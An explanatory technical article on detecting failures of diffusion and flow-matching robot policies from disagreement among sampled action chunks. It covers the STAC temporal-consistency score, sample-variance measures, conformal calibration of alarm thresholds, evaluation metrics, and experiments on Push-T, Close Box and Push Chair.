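# Action-disagreement scores for detecting failures of diffusion and flow-matching robot policies

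## How sampled robot actions can reveal trouble

A monitoring program computes an action-disagreement score from a robot's planned movements while the robot works, to warn that it may soon fail. The scores apply to robots whose controller, or *policy*, is a generative model, a neural network that draws plans at random from a learned distribution, much as an image generator produces pictures. Such a policy can produce different plans from the same camera image. The scores assume that plans agree, or differ only in orderly ways, while the task goes well, and conflict or scatter when it does not.

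Most of these policies come from imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task, record the camera images and their own commands, and train a network to reproduce the commands from the images. The resulting policy often works well in situations like the recorded ones, but often behaves unpredictably in situations unlike them, which researchers call *out of distribution*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. Some failed rollouts end with a broken object or a collision, so a warning is most useful while someone can still stop the robot.

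### From noise to a plan

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted the technique behind image generators to robot control. Their policy outputs an *action chunk*, a sequence of future actions such as the next 16 target positions for the gripper. To train it, they take a chunk from a demonstration, add random noise, and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy chunk, the noise level and the observation. At run time the procedure goes backwards. It starts from a chunk of pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each iteration:

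$$A^{i-1} = \alpha\left(A^{i} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(o, A^{i}, i) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $A^i$ is the chunk at noise level $i$, $o$ is the observation, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, and $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. A fixed schedule sets $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ at each level. The chunk at level zero is the plan. Chi and colleagues used 100 iterations in simulation. On a real robot, a faster sampling method needed only 10 iterations, which cut the delay to a tenth of a second.

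Flow matching, which Yaron Lipman and co-workers introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022), reaches a chunk by another route. The network learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed of travel for any partly noisy chunk at any "flow time" $s$ between 0 and 1. For training, one mixes a demonstrated chunk $A$ with noise $\varepsilon$:

$$A^s = sA + (1-s)\varepsilon$$

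As $s$ grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to data with constant velocity $A - \varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict that velocity. To generate a plan, the program starts from noise and takes small steps:

$$A^{s+\delta} = A^s + \delta\, v_\theta(A^s, o, s)$$

*StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for generative models, explains that straight training paths also make the learned paths straighter, so a few steps are enough. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps. (The paper gives the target velocity as noise minus action, but its stepping rule needs the opposite sign.) The π0 model is a *generalist policy*, a large network trained on many tasks that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

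In flow matching, all the randomness comes from the starting noise, while diffusion adds more as it generates the plan. With either method, a program can sample a batch of plans for one observation by starting from many different noise chunks in parallel. The monitors work from samples because calculating the probability of a particular plan takes a lot of computation.

### Several right ways to act

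The policies sample their actions randomly because people do the same task in different ways. In Push-T, a standard test task, the robot must push a T-shaped block onto a target outline, and from some positions it can go round the block on the left or the right. Demonstrations contain both routes. A network that minimises its average error tends to compromise between them and drive straight into the block. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) calls such compromises mode-averaging artifacts and credits diffusion policies with avoiding them.

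A diffusion policy can represent the two routes as separate peaks of its distribution, called *action modes*. The starting noise helps determine which peak a sample ends up in. In the Push-T test, Chi and colleagues found that their policy approached from either side about equally often and stayed with one side within each rollout.

Drawing a whole chunk of actions at once helps the robot stay on one route within that chunk. If the policy drew every action separately, one action could belong to the left-hand route and the next to the right-hand one, and the gripper would jitter between them. The next chunk is a fresh draw, however, so it may follow the other route. The basic difficulty for any monitor is that two plans can be far apart and both be good.

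### Predict, execute, predict again

A policy of this kind predicts a chunk of $H$ actions (the *prediction horizon*), the robot executes the first $k$ (the *execution horizon*), and the policy then predicts a new chunk from a new observation. With $H = 16$ and $k = 8$, the chunk predicted at timestep 0 covers timesteps 0 to 15, and the robot executes actions 0 to 7. At timestep 8, the policy predicts a new chunk for timesteps 8 to 23, so timesteps 8 to 15 now have two planned actions each, one from each chunk. These $H - k = 8$ timesteps are the *overlap*.

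Chi and colleagues found $k = 8$ best for most of their tasks, because longer execution made the robot slow to react and shorter execution lost some consistency. Black and colleagues used $H = 50$ and executed 16 or 25 actions, depending on the robot, which left an overlap of 34 or 25 actions. A policy that executes its entire chunk, or predicts a single action at a time, has no overlap.

Why should the overlap carry any information about failure? Chi and colleagues work through a toy case that suggests an answer. Suppose the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings follows $x_{t+1} = Px_t + Qa_t$, apart from random disturbances, and the demonstrator always acts by the rule $a_t = -Gx_t$. Write $M = P - QG$. A perfect imitator must then give $-GM^jx_t$ as its action $j$ steps ahead, so it has to have learned, at least implicitly, how the world responds to its actions. Now take the new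 chunk's action for the same timestep and subtract it from the old one. For $j \ge k$ the difference is

$$GM^{\,j-k}\left(x_{t+k} - M^k x_t\right)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the actual state and the state the old plan implied. In this toy case, disagreement on the overlap is therefore prediction error weighted by how much it affects the action. Real policies are nonlinear and random, so sampling noise and switches between modes also add to the disagreement.

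### Three comparisons

The literature uses the word "consistency" loosely, and it helps to keep apart three things that a monitor can compare.

- **Successive plans.** The monitor compares what the policy planned at one inference with what it plans at the next, on the overlap. A number that grows with this disagreement is a *temporal consistency score* (the name is unfortunate, since a high score means inconsistency).
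- **Samples for one observation.** The monitor draws many chunks for a single camera image and measures how much they differ from one another, their *sample spread*. Time plays no part in this.
- **Copies of the model.** The monitor gives one observation to several separately trained or slightly perturbed versions of the policy and measures their *model disagreement*.

One measure of disagreement can be high while another is low. A policy that is evenly split between left and right has a large sample spread at every inference, yet its action distribution may hardly change from one inference to the next. Two copies of a policy may each produce tightly bunched samples and still disagree completely, if one copy's samples go left and the other's go right.

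### Ambiguity and ignorance

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is ambiguity in the data itself, such as when demonstrators acted differently in the same situation. More demonstrations would not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more of the right data would reduce. A robot facing an unfamiliar object has epistemic uncertainty, which is usually the more worrying kind when monitoring for failures.

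*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal way to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the pooled predictions of all the models that are plausible given the training data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

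Suppose two copies of a policy each go left half the time and right half the time. Their pooled actions have one bit of entropy, and so do each copy's, so the epistemic part is zero. If instead one copy always goes left and the other always goes right, the pooled actions still have one bit of entropy but each copy's have none, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Someone who samples only one copy sees a full bit of uncertainty in the harmless case and none in the other. Römer and colleagues object to single-model entropy because it mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in this way. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already acknowledged a similar problem with the variance of one policy's samples in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. They wrote that measuring epistemic uncertainty would take several trained policies, which they avoided because of the computation required.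 Whether sample spread predicts failure in practice is still an empirical question. A policy's samples may well become more scattered in unfamiliar situations, but the definition does not guarantee it.

### From a score to an alarm

A score needs a threshold before it can be used to stop a robot. The threshold is usually based on how high the score rose in a *calibration set*, a small collection of rollouts in which the policy succeeded. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, introduces a monitor named FIPER and gives two reasons for leaving failures out of the set. Producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many ways to fail for any collection to cover them all.

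Isolated high values are common even in good rollouts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) notes that replanning occurs naturally during success and that only persistent replanning suggests failure. Monitors therefore usually combine scores over time, by summing them from the start or over a recent window, or by smoothing them. The designer then picks a tolerated false-alarm rate $\delta$, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that about 95% of the calibration rollouts stay below it throughout. Some monitors change the threshold during a rollout.

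Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns this into a guarantee by using ranks. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, its peak score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so it seldom exceeds a suitably high threshold. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of the calibration set. Agia and colleagues used 50 rollouts for each simulated task but only 10 on a real robot. With 10, even if the threshold is set at the highest observed score, the next success has up to a one in eleven chance of exceeding it.

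The guarantee limits false alarms only under familiar conditions. It does not ensure that the monitor will catch failures, or that it will avoid false alarms when the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. The choice of calibration rollouts also matters. Agia and colleagues manually removed successful rollouts with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter. When they calibrated on human demonstrations instead, false alarms rose significantly, which they attributed to the policy's rollouts diverging from the demonstrations.

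### Measuring the monitors

Evaluations count a failed rollout as a positive. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm at any point, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts that never raise one. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, and chance level is 0.5. Plain accuracy can be high even when a monitor is useless. In one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts under familiar conditions, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 91% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

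*Detection time* is the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout. Dividing it by the maximum length of a rollout gives a normalized detection time (DT) between 0 and 1. The average covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so it means little alone: an alarm at the first timestep of every rollout gives a perfect DT of 0. Römer and colleagues proposed *timestep-wise accuracy* (TWA) in the FIPER paper to reward accuracy and speed together. A detected failure earns $1 - \mathrm{DT}$ instead of 1:

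$$\mathrm{TWA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{TPR}\times(1 - \overline{\mathrm{DT}}) + \mathrm{TNR}\right]$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{DT}}$ is the average over detected failures. Four invented monitors show how the numbers behave:

| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Mean DT | Balanced accuracy | TWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raises an alarm at the start of every rollout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
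| Makes no errors, but flags failures only at the time limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Catches 90% of failures, on average halfway through, with 10% false alarms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

So a fairly good monitor can have a TWA in the 0.60s. Every measure of speed here relies on labels that cover whole rollouts and don't mark when a rollout goes wrong. An early alarm in a rollout that later fails therefore gets full credit, even if nothing was wrong at the time.

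More recent work also uses F1 and ROC-AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that fall on failed rollouts. ROC-AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 again at chance. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes ROC-AUC from the first quarter of each rollout to test whether the score can warn of failure early.

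### Four views

Researchers take four main positions on which disagreement to measure. Agia and colleagues hold that the policy's distribution of plans should change little between consecutive inferences where the plans overlap in time, and they measure the change with statistical temporal action consistency (STAC). In the FIPER paper, Römer and colleagues argue that samples for one observation should cluster tightly around their modes, however far apart the modes are, and use action-chunk entropy (ACE) to detect when they do not. Huang and colleagues and *VLA-FAIL* avoid extra sampling by comparing the one chunk that the policy produces anyway with the unexecuted part of the previous chunk. In their 2026 paper, Römer and colleagues measure velocity-field disagreement between copies of the policy, reasoning that the copies should agree where the training data determine what to do and diverge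 elsewhere.

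## The view that successive action distributions should agree

Agia and colleagues introduced STAC, the earliest of these scores, in October 2024. They designed it to detect *erratic failures*, in which a policy's plans conflict from one inference to the next and the robot may jitter, hit its surroundings or knock things over. STAC is half of a monitor called Sentinel. The other half is a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress. Its job is to find *confident failures*, in which the plans agree with one another but do not solve the task. (The Sentinel paper calls these task progression failures.)

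Earlier monitors checked whether a robot's sensors agreed with one another or whether its perception system's outputs stayed consistent over time. Agia and colleagues applied a similar check to the robot's plans.

### An implicit forecast

The actions that a policy plans at timestep 0 for timesteps 8 to 15 only make sense if the gripper and the objects have reached certain places by then. Agia and colleagues therefore liken the policy to one with an "internal world model", an implicit forecast of how its actions will change the scene. In familiar conditions the forecast should be accurate, so at timestep 8 the robot should be in roughly the forecast state, and its new plans for timesteps 8 to 15 should resemble the old ones. In unfamiliar conditions the forecast may be wrong. For example, if a box is larger than any in the demonstrations, its lid will not be in the forecast position, and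 the new plans will probably differ from the old ones.

They hypothesize that large differences between successive action distributions correlate with later failure. The linear toy case in *Diffusion Policy* supports part of this, since disagreement there is a weighted prediction error. The link between prediction error and failure is weaker, because robots replan to recover from bad forecasts, and a robot that confidently reaches for the wrong place may arrive in exactly the state it planned for. The hypothesis is therefore about what usually happens, and it needs experimental support. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia's doctoral dissertation (2026), restated the hypothesis and kept the formulas and settings.

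### Why STAC compares batches of plans

The simplest check would subtract the new chunk from the unexecuted part of the old one. But *SEAM* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth the motion of chunk-based policies, points out that two fresh draws can land in incompatible action modes even when the robot's observations have hardly changed. Comparing batches of plans largely removes this problem, because two batches from a policy split evenly between modes look the same even if single plans from them conflict. A difference between large batches indicates that the proportion of plans in each mode has shifted, or that the policy now produces new kinds of plans.

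### Computing the score

The monitor repeats the following steps throughout a rollout.

1. At timestep $t$, it draws $B$ chunks for the current observation, in parallel on a graphics processor. The robot executes the first $k$ actions of one chunk.
2. At timestep $t+k$, it draws $B$ new chunks for the new observation.
3. It keeps the last $H-k$ actions of each old chunk and the first $H-k$ actions of each new one. Both batches now describe the same future timesteps.
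4. It computes a statistical distance between the two batches.
5. It adds the distance to a running total and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

The monitor needs only one batch per inference because it compares the early part of each batch with the previous batch and the late part with the next one.

For the distance, Agia and colleagues mostly use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Write $x_1, \dots, x_B$ for the trimmed old plans and $y_1, \dots, y_B$ for the trimmed new ones. A kernel measures how similar two plans are, from 1 for identical plans down towards 0 for distant ones:

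$$\kappa(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right)$$

The distance is then

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,y_j)$$

Strictly, this is an estimate of the squared MMD. It is the average similarity among the old plans, plus the average similarity among the new plans, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If the batches are interchangeable, the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel like this one, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so in principle the distance responds to any difference between them, not just to a change in the average plan.

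The bandwidth $\beta$ sets how far apart two plans must be to count as different. If it is much too large, all plans count as nearly the same and every distance is close to zero. If it is much too small, any two distinct plans count as different, and the distance is about $2/B$ at every inference whatever the policy does.

The alternative is *KL divergence*, which measures how surprising samples from one distribution would be under another. It requires probability densities, and an exact calculation would have to average over the actions outside the overlap and over all the intermediate noise levels. Agia and colleagues instead estimate each density by placing a Gaussian bump on every sample. With $\hat p_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ for these estimates, the two versions are

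$$\hat D_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}(y_i)}{\hat p_{\text{old}}(y_i)}, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log\frac{\hat p_{\text{old}}(x_i)}{\hat p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}$$

The forward version is large when the new batch contains plans that were improbable before, and the reverse version is large when old plans have become improbable.

Whichever distance $\hat D$ the monitor uses, its temporal consistency score at timestep $t = jk$ is the total so far:

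$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D_i$$

where $\hat D_i$ compares the batches drawn at timesteps $ik$ and $(i+1)k$. Agia and colleagues give two reasons for summing. A robot that jitters may have distances only slightly above normal at each inference, and these add up. The sum also reveals a policy that is inconsistent more often than usual, even if no single inconsistency is exceptional. The total also grows with the length of the rollout, however, so a slow success can cross the threshold too.

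### A worked example

In a simple example, the overlap is one timestep and the action is a single number, $-1$ for passing an obstacle on the left and $+1$ for passing it on the right. With $B = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the similarity of two actions is $\kappa(x,y) = \exp(-(x-y)^2)$, which is 1 for identical actions and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ for opposite ones.

Suppose the old batch is $\{-1,+1\}$ and the new one is $\{+1,+1\}$, as when a policy commits to the right-hand route. The old batch forms four ordered pairs, including each action with itself, and their average similarity is $(1 + 1 + 0.018 + 0.018)/4 = 0.509$. The average within the new batch is 1. Across the two batches, two pairs match and two do not, so the average is again 0.509. The distance is $0.509 + 1 - 2 \times 0.509 = 0.49$. The same arithmetic gives the other MMD values below, and the KL columns use Gaussian bumps of the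 same width.

| Old batch → new batch | What happened | MMD | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {−1, +1} → {−1, +1} | Policy stays undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {−1, +1} → {+1, +1} | Policy commits to the right | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| {+1, +1} → {−1, +1} | Policy becomes undecided again | 0.49 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| {+1, +1} → {−1, −1} | Policy reverses | 1.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| {+1, +1} → {+1, +1} | Policy stays with the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

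An undecided policy scores 0 as long as it stays equally undecided. Under MMD, a reversal scores four times as high as a commitment, which is the desired ordering. The last row scores 0 even if the right-hand route is blocked and the robot is about to hit a wall, which is why STAC misses confident failures.

Any competent policy has to commit to one side at some point, but committing scores 0.49, the same as becoming undecided again. The threshold partly accounts for this, since successful calibration rollouts also contain commitments. The hypothesis only requires that the new plans be well represented among the old ones, and a policy that commits meets this requirement. Forward KL fits the hypothesis best because, in the example, it is twice as high for renewed indecision as for commitment.

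The formula also doesn't depend on which plan the robot executed. Suppose the robot started executing the left-hand plan from the batch $\{-1,+1\}$ and the next batch is $\{+1,+1\}$. The robot has to turn back, but the distance is 0.49, the same as if it had been going right all along.

### How many samples the comparison needs

Two samples are far too few in practice. If the policy's distribution is an even split at both inferences, each batch of two is a random draw, and one time in eight the batches come out as $\{+1,+1\}$ and $\{-1,-1\}$ in one order or the other. The distance is then 1.96 although nothing has changed. Gretton and colleagues note that this way of estimating MMD has an upward bias, and its size is easy to work out. If both batches come from the same distribution, and two independent plans have an average similarity of $\mu$, the expected distance is

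$$\frac{2}{B}(1-\mu)$$

For the even split, $\mu$ is 0.509. With two samples the expected distance is 0.49, so noise alone produces as large a distance as a commitment. The expected distance falls to 0.031 with 32 samples and 0.004 with 256. The noise is larger when the policy has several modes, because the plans are less alike and $\mu$ is lower. This fits the finding by Agia and colleagues that they needed 256 samples in the tasks with the most varied plans, while 32 were enough elsewhere. When Römer and colleagues later compared STAC with their own score, they used 128 samples for Push-T and 32 for their other tasks, and ran STAC on only the position components of the actions.

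The number of kernel evaluations grows with the square of the batch size and reaches roughly a quarter of a million per inference for 256 samples. This is little work for a graphics processor, but generating the plans takes more, since the policies in the Sentinel experiments used 100 denoising iterations per plan. Agia and colleagues call STAC's computational overhead negligible, which assumes that the robot's computer can generate the whole batch in parallel.

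### The bound on false alarms

To set the threshold, Agia and colleagues compute the final total $\eta$ for each of $M$ successful calibration rollouts. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\delta$, they take as $\gamma$ the $r$-th smallest total, where

$$r = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 rollouts and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest total. The recipe comes from conformal prediction, and the proof follows Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

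The claim is that a new successful rollout, drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration set, has probability at most $\delta$ of ever raising an alarm. The monitor checks the total at every inference, so each rollout has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. Conformal prediction cannot handle these checks one by one, because it requires independent samples and successive moments of one rollout are far from independent. The proof avoids this problem by considering only the end of the rollout.

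Let $\eta^*$ be the new rollout's final total. Among the $M+1$ final totals, it is equally likely to take any rank (ties only help). The probability that it is no higher than the $r$-th smallest calibration total is therefore at least $r/(M+1)$, which by the choice of $r$ is at least $1-\delta$. Hence

$$P(\eta^* > \gamma) \le \delta$$

Now consider the earlier checks. Each distance is zero or more, so the total never decreases:

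$$\eta_0 \le \eta_k \le \eta_{2k} \le \dots \le \eta^*$$

If the total exceeds $\gamma$ at any moment, it still exceeds $\gamma$ at the end. So a rollout raises an alarm if and only if $\eta^* > \gamma$, which has probability at most $\delta$. With 50 calibration rollouts, a false alarm requires the new total to rank among the top two of 51, which has a probability of 3.9%.

### What the bound leaves open

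The argument assumes that the estimated distances are never negative, which depends on the estimator. The MMD formula above meets this condition because it includes each sample's similarity to itself. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate that omits these terms and can be negative. In the worked example, it gives an unchanged split a score of −0.98 instead of 0. The KL estimates can also be negative. With old plans $\{0,0\}$, new plans $\{-1,+1\}$ and $\beta = 4$, forward KL is −0.13, so the proof does not strictly cover the KL versions of STAC. Calibrating on the highest total that each rollout reaches fixes this, because the ranking argument then works without the assumption.

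Calibration needs at least 19 rollouts to support a 5% rate, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest total. With 10 rollouts and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $r = \lceil 11 \times 0.95 \rceil = 11$, but there are only 10 totals. The threshold must then be infinite to satisfy the guarantee, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

Even with enough rollouts, the 5% bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets one might have collected. Someone who deploys a robot has only one set, which may give a higher rate. If 50 rollouts set the threshold at the second-highest total, the actual false-alarm rate will exceed 5% for about 28% of possible calibration sets and will exceed 10% for about 3% of them. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not meet the bound exactly. In one simulated task, STAC raised false alarms in 6% of successes under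 familiar conditions with MMD and in 10% with forward KL.

Most importantly, the bound covers only successes like those in the calibration set. Agia and colleagues say that a guarantee of detecting failures, or of avoiding false alarms in unfamiliar conditions, would need either assumptions about those conditions or recorded failures to calibrate on. Angelopoulos and Bates note that conformal guarantees hold for any score, including random noise, but that their usefulness depends on the score. Even a score that is always zero would satisfy the bound, so experiments are needed to show whether STAC separates failures from successes.

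### The experiments

Agia and colleagues trained a separate diffusion policy for each task and recorded its successes and failures. They ran the monitors on these recordings, so no alarm stopped a robot. Three of their tasks are relevant to erratic failures.

- In **Push-T**, the simulated task with the T-shaped block, the policy learned from 200 demonstrations. It succeeds if the block covers more than 90% of its target within 300 timesteps. The unfamiliar versions change the block's size and proportions.
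- In **Close Box**, two simulated mobile robots must close a box's three lids within 24 seconds. The policy learned from 50 demonstrations, and the unfamiliar versions rescale the box. Agia and colleagues use it mainly to test for erratic failures, since the robots tend to collide with the box or its lids.
- In **Push Chair**, a real one-armed mobile robot must tuck a chair under a table. Its policy learned from 15 videos of people. The unfamiliar versions start the chair in new positions, and the usual failure is that the chair rotates away when the robot pushes it.

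| Setting | Push-T | Close Box | Push Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per inference, $B$ | 256 | 32 | 256 |
| Prediction horizon, $H$ | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Execution horizon, $k$ | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlap, $H-k$ | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Numbers in each trimmed plan | 16 | 144 | 72 |
| MMD bandwidth | Median heuristic | 1 / action dimensions | Median heuristic |
| KL bandwidth | Based on the samples' covariance | 1 | Based on the samples' covariance |
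| Calibration rollouts | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The median heuristic bases the bandwidth on the typical distance between samples. The trimmed plans contain only velocities. Agia and colleagues left out the gripper's open and close commands because these take just two values and would add noise to the distance.

#### Close Box

The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with rescaled ones. Across both conditions, STAC with MMD detected 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 94% of the successes. The table compares it with other scores that Agia and colleagues summed and calibrated in the same way.

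| Score | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC with MMD | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| STAC with reverse KL | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| STAC with forward KL | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruction error, using the previous observation | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Denoising error | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Closest-plan distance | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Dissimilarity of observations | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
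| Variance of sampled plans | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The dissimilarity score measures how far the policy's internal encoding of its observations is from the encodings in the calibration set. It raised false alarms in 2% of successes with familiar boxes and 100% with rescaled boxes. STAC's false alarm rate rose only from 6% to 7%. This is probably the best evidence for looking at a policy's plans instead of its observations, since a box can look new and still be easy to close.

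Two scores based on the diffusion model itself come much closer to STAC, within two percentage points of its accuracy. For the denoising error, the monitor adds noise to plans that the policy has just generated and checks how well the network estimates that noise. For the reconstruction error, the policy also has to remove the noise. The version in the table tests whether the policy could have produced its new plans from the previous observation, so it also measures consistency over time. The Close Box results therefore show that STAC works, but give little reason to prefer it to these alternatives on accuracy alone. Agia and colleagues point to other advantages of STAC. It needs only samples, whereas reconstruction repeats the denoising process several times and the denoising error exists only for diffusion policies.

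In failed rollouts, which could last up to 24 seconds, STAC raised its alarms after an average of 7.2 seconds with familiar boxes and 14.7 seconds with rescaled ones. These times fit Agia's description of the method in the dissertation as detecting failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

#### Push-T

Push-T is the harder test for any consistency score, because the policy has several good ways to approach the block. STAC was the only method to reach a balanced accuracy above 90%. The variance of the sampled plans did poorly, which Agia and colleagues attribute to its being high in both successes and failures. The dissimilarity score, which had failed badly on rescaled boxes, did well here. They attribute this to chance, because unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure in this task.

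They also tested whether comparison over time would improve the other scores, and it helped marginally at best. The closest-plan distance compares plans over time without comparing distributions. It takes the unexecuted part of the plan that the robot is following and finds the nearest of the $B$ new plans. In Push-T it did worse than the scores that ignored time, mainly because it raised more false alarms. Even when the policy is behaving normally, a batch of new plans may not include one close to the plan the robot was following. So most of the evidence for comparing distributions over time, as STAC does, comes from Push-T.

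The Push-T policy usually fails by getting stuck with the block on the target but in the wrong orientation. STAC detected most of these failures, so the plans must have kept changing even while the block stayed still. This is slightly at odds with the theory, since one might expect a stuck policy to repeat the same plan and score close to zero.

#### Push Chair

The real-world test covered 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts. STAC, this time with reverse KL, detected 8 of the failures and raised one false alarm. The variance of the sampled plans detected 6 failures, also with one false alarm, and the closest-plan distance detected 7 with two false alarms. STAC's average detection time was 9.8 seconds.

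These results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to rank the methods. The exact 95% confidence interval for 8 detections out of 10 is 44% to 97%, which includes the results of both rivals. With only 10 calibration rollouts, the threshold also could not guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. The single false alarm in 10 describes only this robot and this chair.

### How the design choices affect detection

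Using a statistical distance matters more than which one is used. Agia and colleagues found that MMD and both versions of KL divergence performed comparably in Push-T, and all three had an accuracy above 90% in Close Box. Forward KL matches the hypothesis better than reverse KL does, but in Close Box it raised false alarms in 11% of successes, compared with 6% for MMD and 4% for reverse KL.

The length of the prediction horizon, $H$, also makes little difference. With $H$ at 8, 12 and 16, accuracy was 93%, 93% and 98% in a separate Close Box test, and 90%, 80% and 85% in Push Chair, where one rollout accounts for 5 points. With $H = 8$, the monitor detected all 10 failures in Push Chair but raised two false alarms. Agia and colleagues suggest the effect is small because they calibrate and test with the same horizon. They also suggest comparing a shorter stretch of the plans when the later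 actions vary a lot.

The execution horizon has a much larger effect. In Push-T, with the true negative rate above 95% across the settings, the share of failures that STAC detected depended heavily on how many actions the robot executed between inferences:

| Execution horizon, $k$ | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 8 | 95% |

Agia and colleagues explain that the scene changes little within two timesteps. The policy's forecast has had little time to go wrong, so the old and new distributions are similar even in a rollout that will fail. Sampling noise may add to the problem. A full Push-T rollout contains 37 comparisons with $k = 8$ and 149 with $k = 2$. At the noise level of the even split with 256 samples, noise would add about 0.14 to the total with $k = 8$ and 0.57 with $k = 2$, and the larger figure is more than a commitment adds. The threshold rises with the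 noise, which makes a real conflict harder to detect.

Agia and colleagues recommend a smaller $k$ in fast-moving or unpredictable scenes, where even a good forecast goes out of date quickly, to avoid excessively large distances. Engineers normally choose $k$ to make the robot move well, not to make it easy to monitor. If they reduce it so that the robot reacts faster, STAC may become less likely to detect a failure, and they need to recalibrate the threshold.

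## The view that samples for one observation should cluster

STAC needs an overlap between successive chunks, and it detects less when the robot acts only briefly between inferences. A score based on sample spread needs no overlap, so it can be computed from the first inference, even if the policy executes its chunks in full. It relies on the assumption that when a policy can handle the situation, its sampled plans are all alike or fall into a few tight groups.

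### Variance

The simplest measure of spread is variance. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for generalist policies, defines it as the trace of the samples' covariance matrix, which adds up the variances of all the numbers in a plan. For $B$ sampled plans $x_1, \dots, x_B$ with average $\bar x$, it is

$$V = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\lVert x_j - \bar x\rVert^2$$

Suppose a share $w$ of the plans passes an obstacle on the left and the rest pass it on the right. The variance then splits into

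$$V = wV_L + (1-w)V_R + w(1-w)\lVert m_L - m_R\rVert^2$$

where $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the variances within the two groups and $m_L$ and $m_R$ are their average plans. The first two terms depend on how precise the policy is about each route, which is what the monitor should measure. The third depends on how far apart the routes are, and it is often much larger. For example, take a single timestep at which the routes are 20 cm apart, half the plans follow each, and the plans in each group have a standard deviation of 1 cm. The variance is 1 + 100 = 101 cm². If the policy becomes three times less precise, the variance only rises to 109 cm².

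*Diff-DAgger* (2024), which proposes a way for a robot to decide when it needs human help, makes a similar objection to using the variance among separately trained policies. If a task has several solutions, that variance can be high even in states covered by the training data.

In the box-closing test by Agia and colleagues, the variance of one policy's samples detected only 26% of failures. Its average detection time for familiar boxes was 14.0 seconds, compared with 7.2 for STAC.

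The 26% is more likely to come from plans that stayed bunched together at each inference but moved between inferences than from the policy having several valid ways to act. STAC detected 99% of the failures with the same number of samples. Agia and colleagues attribute the weak result of variance in Push-T to the policy having several valid ways to act, but they class box closing as a task with little variety of this kind. Its demonstrations came from a scripted controller that moved the robots through set waypoints. If the plans did stay bunched together at each inference, the result counts against sample spread in general, and a better measure of spread might not have helped much.

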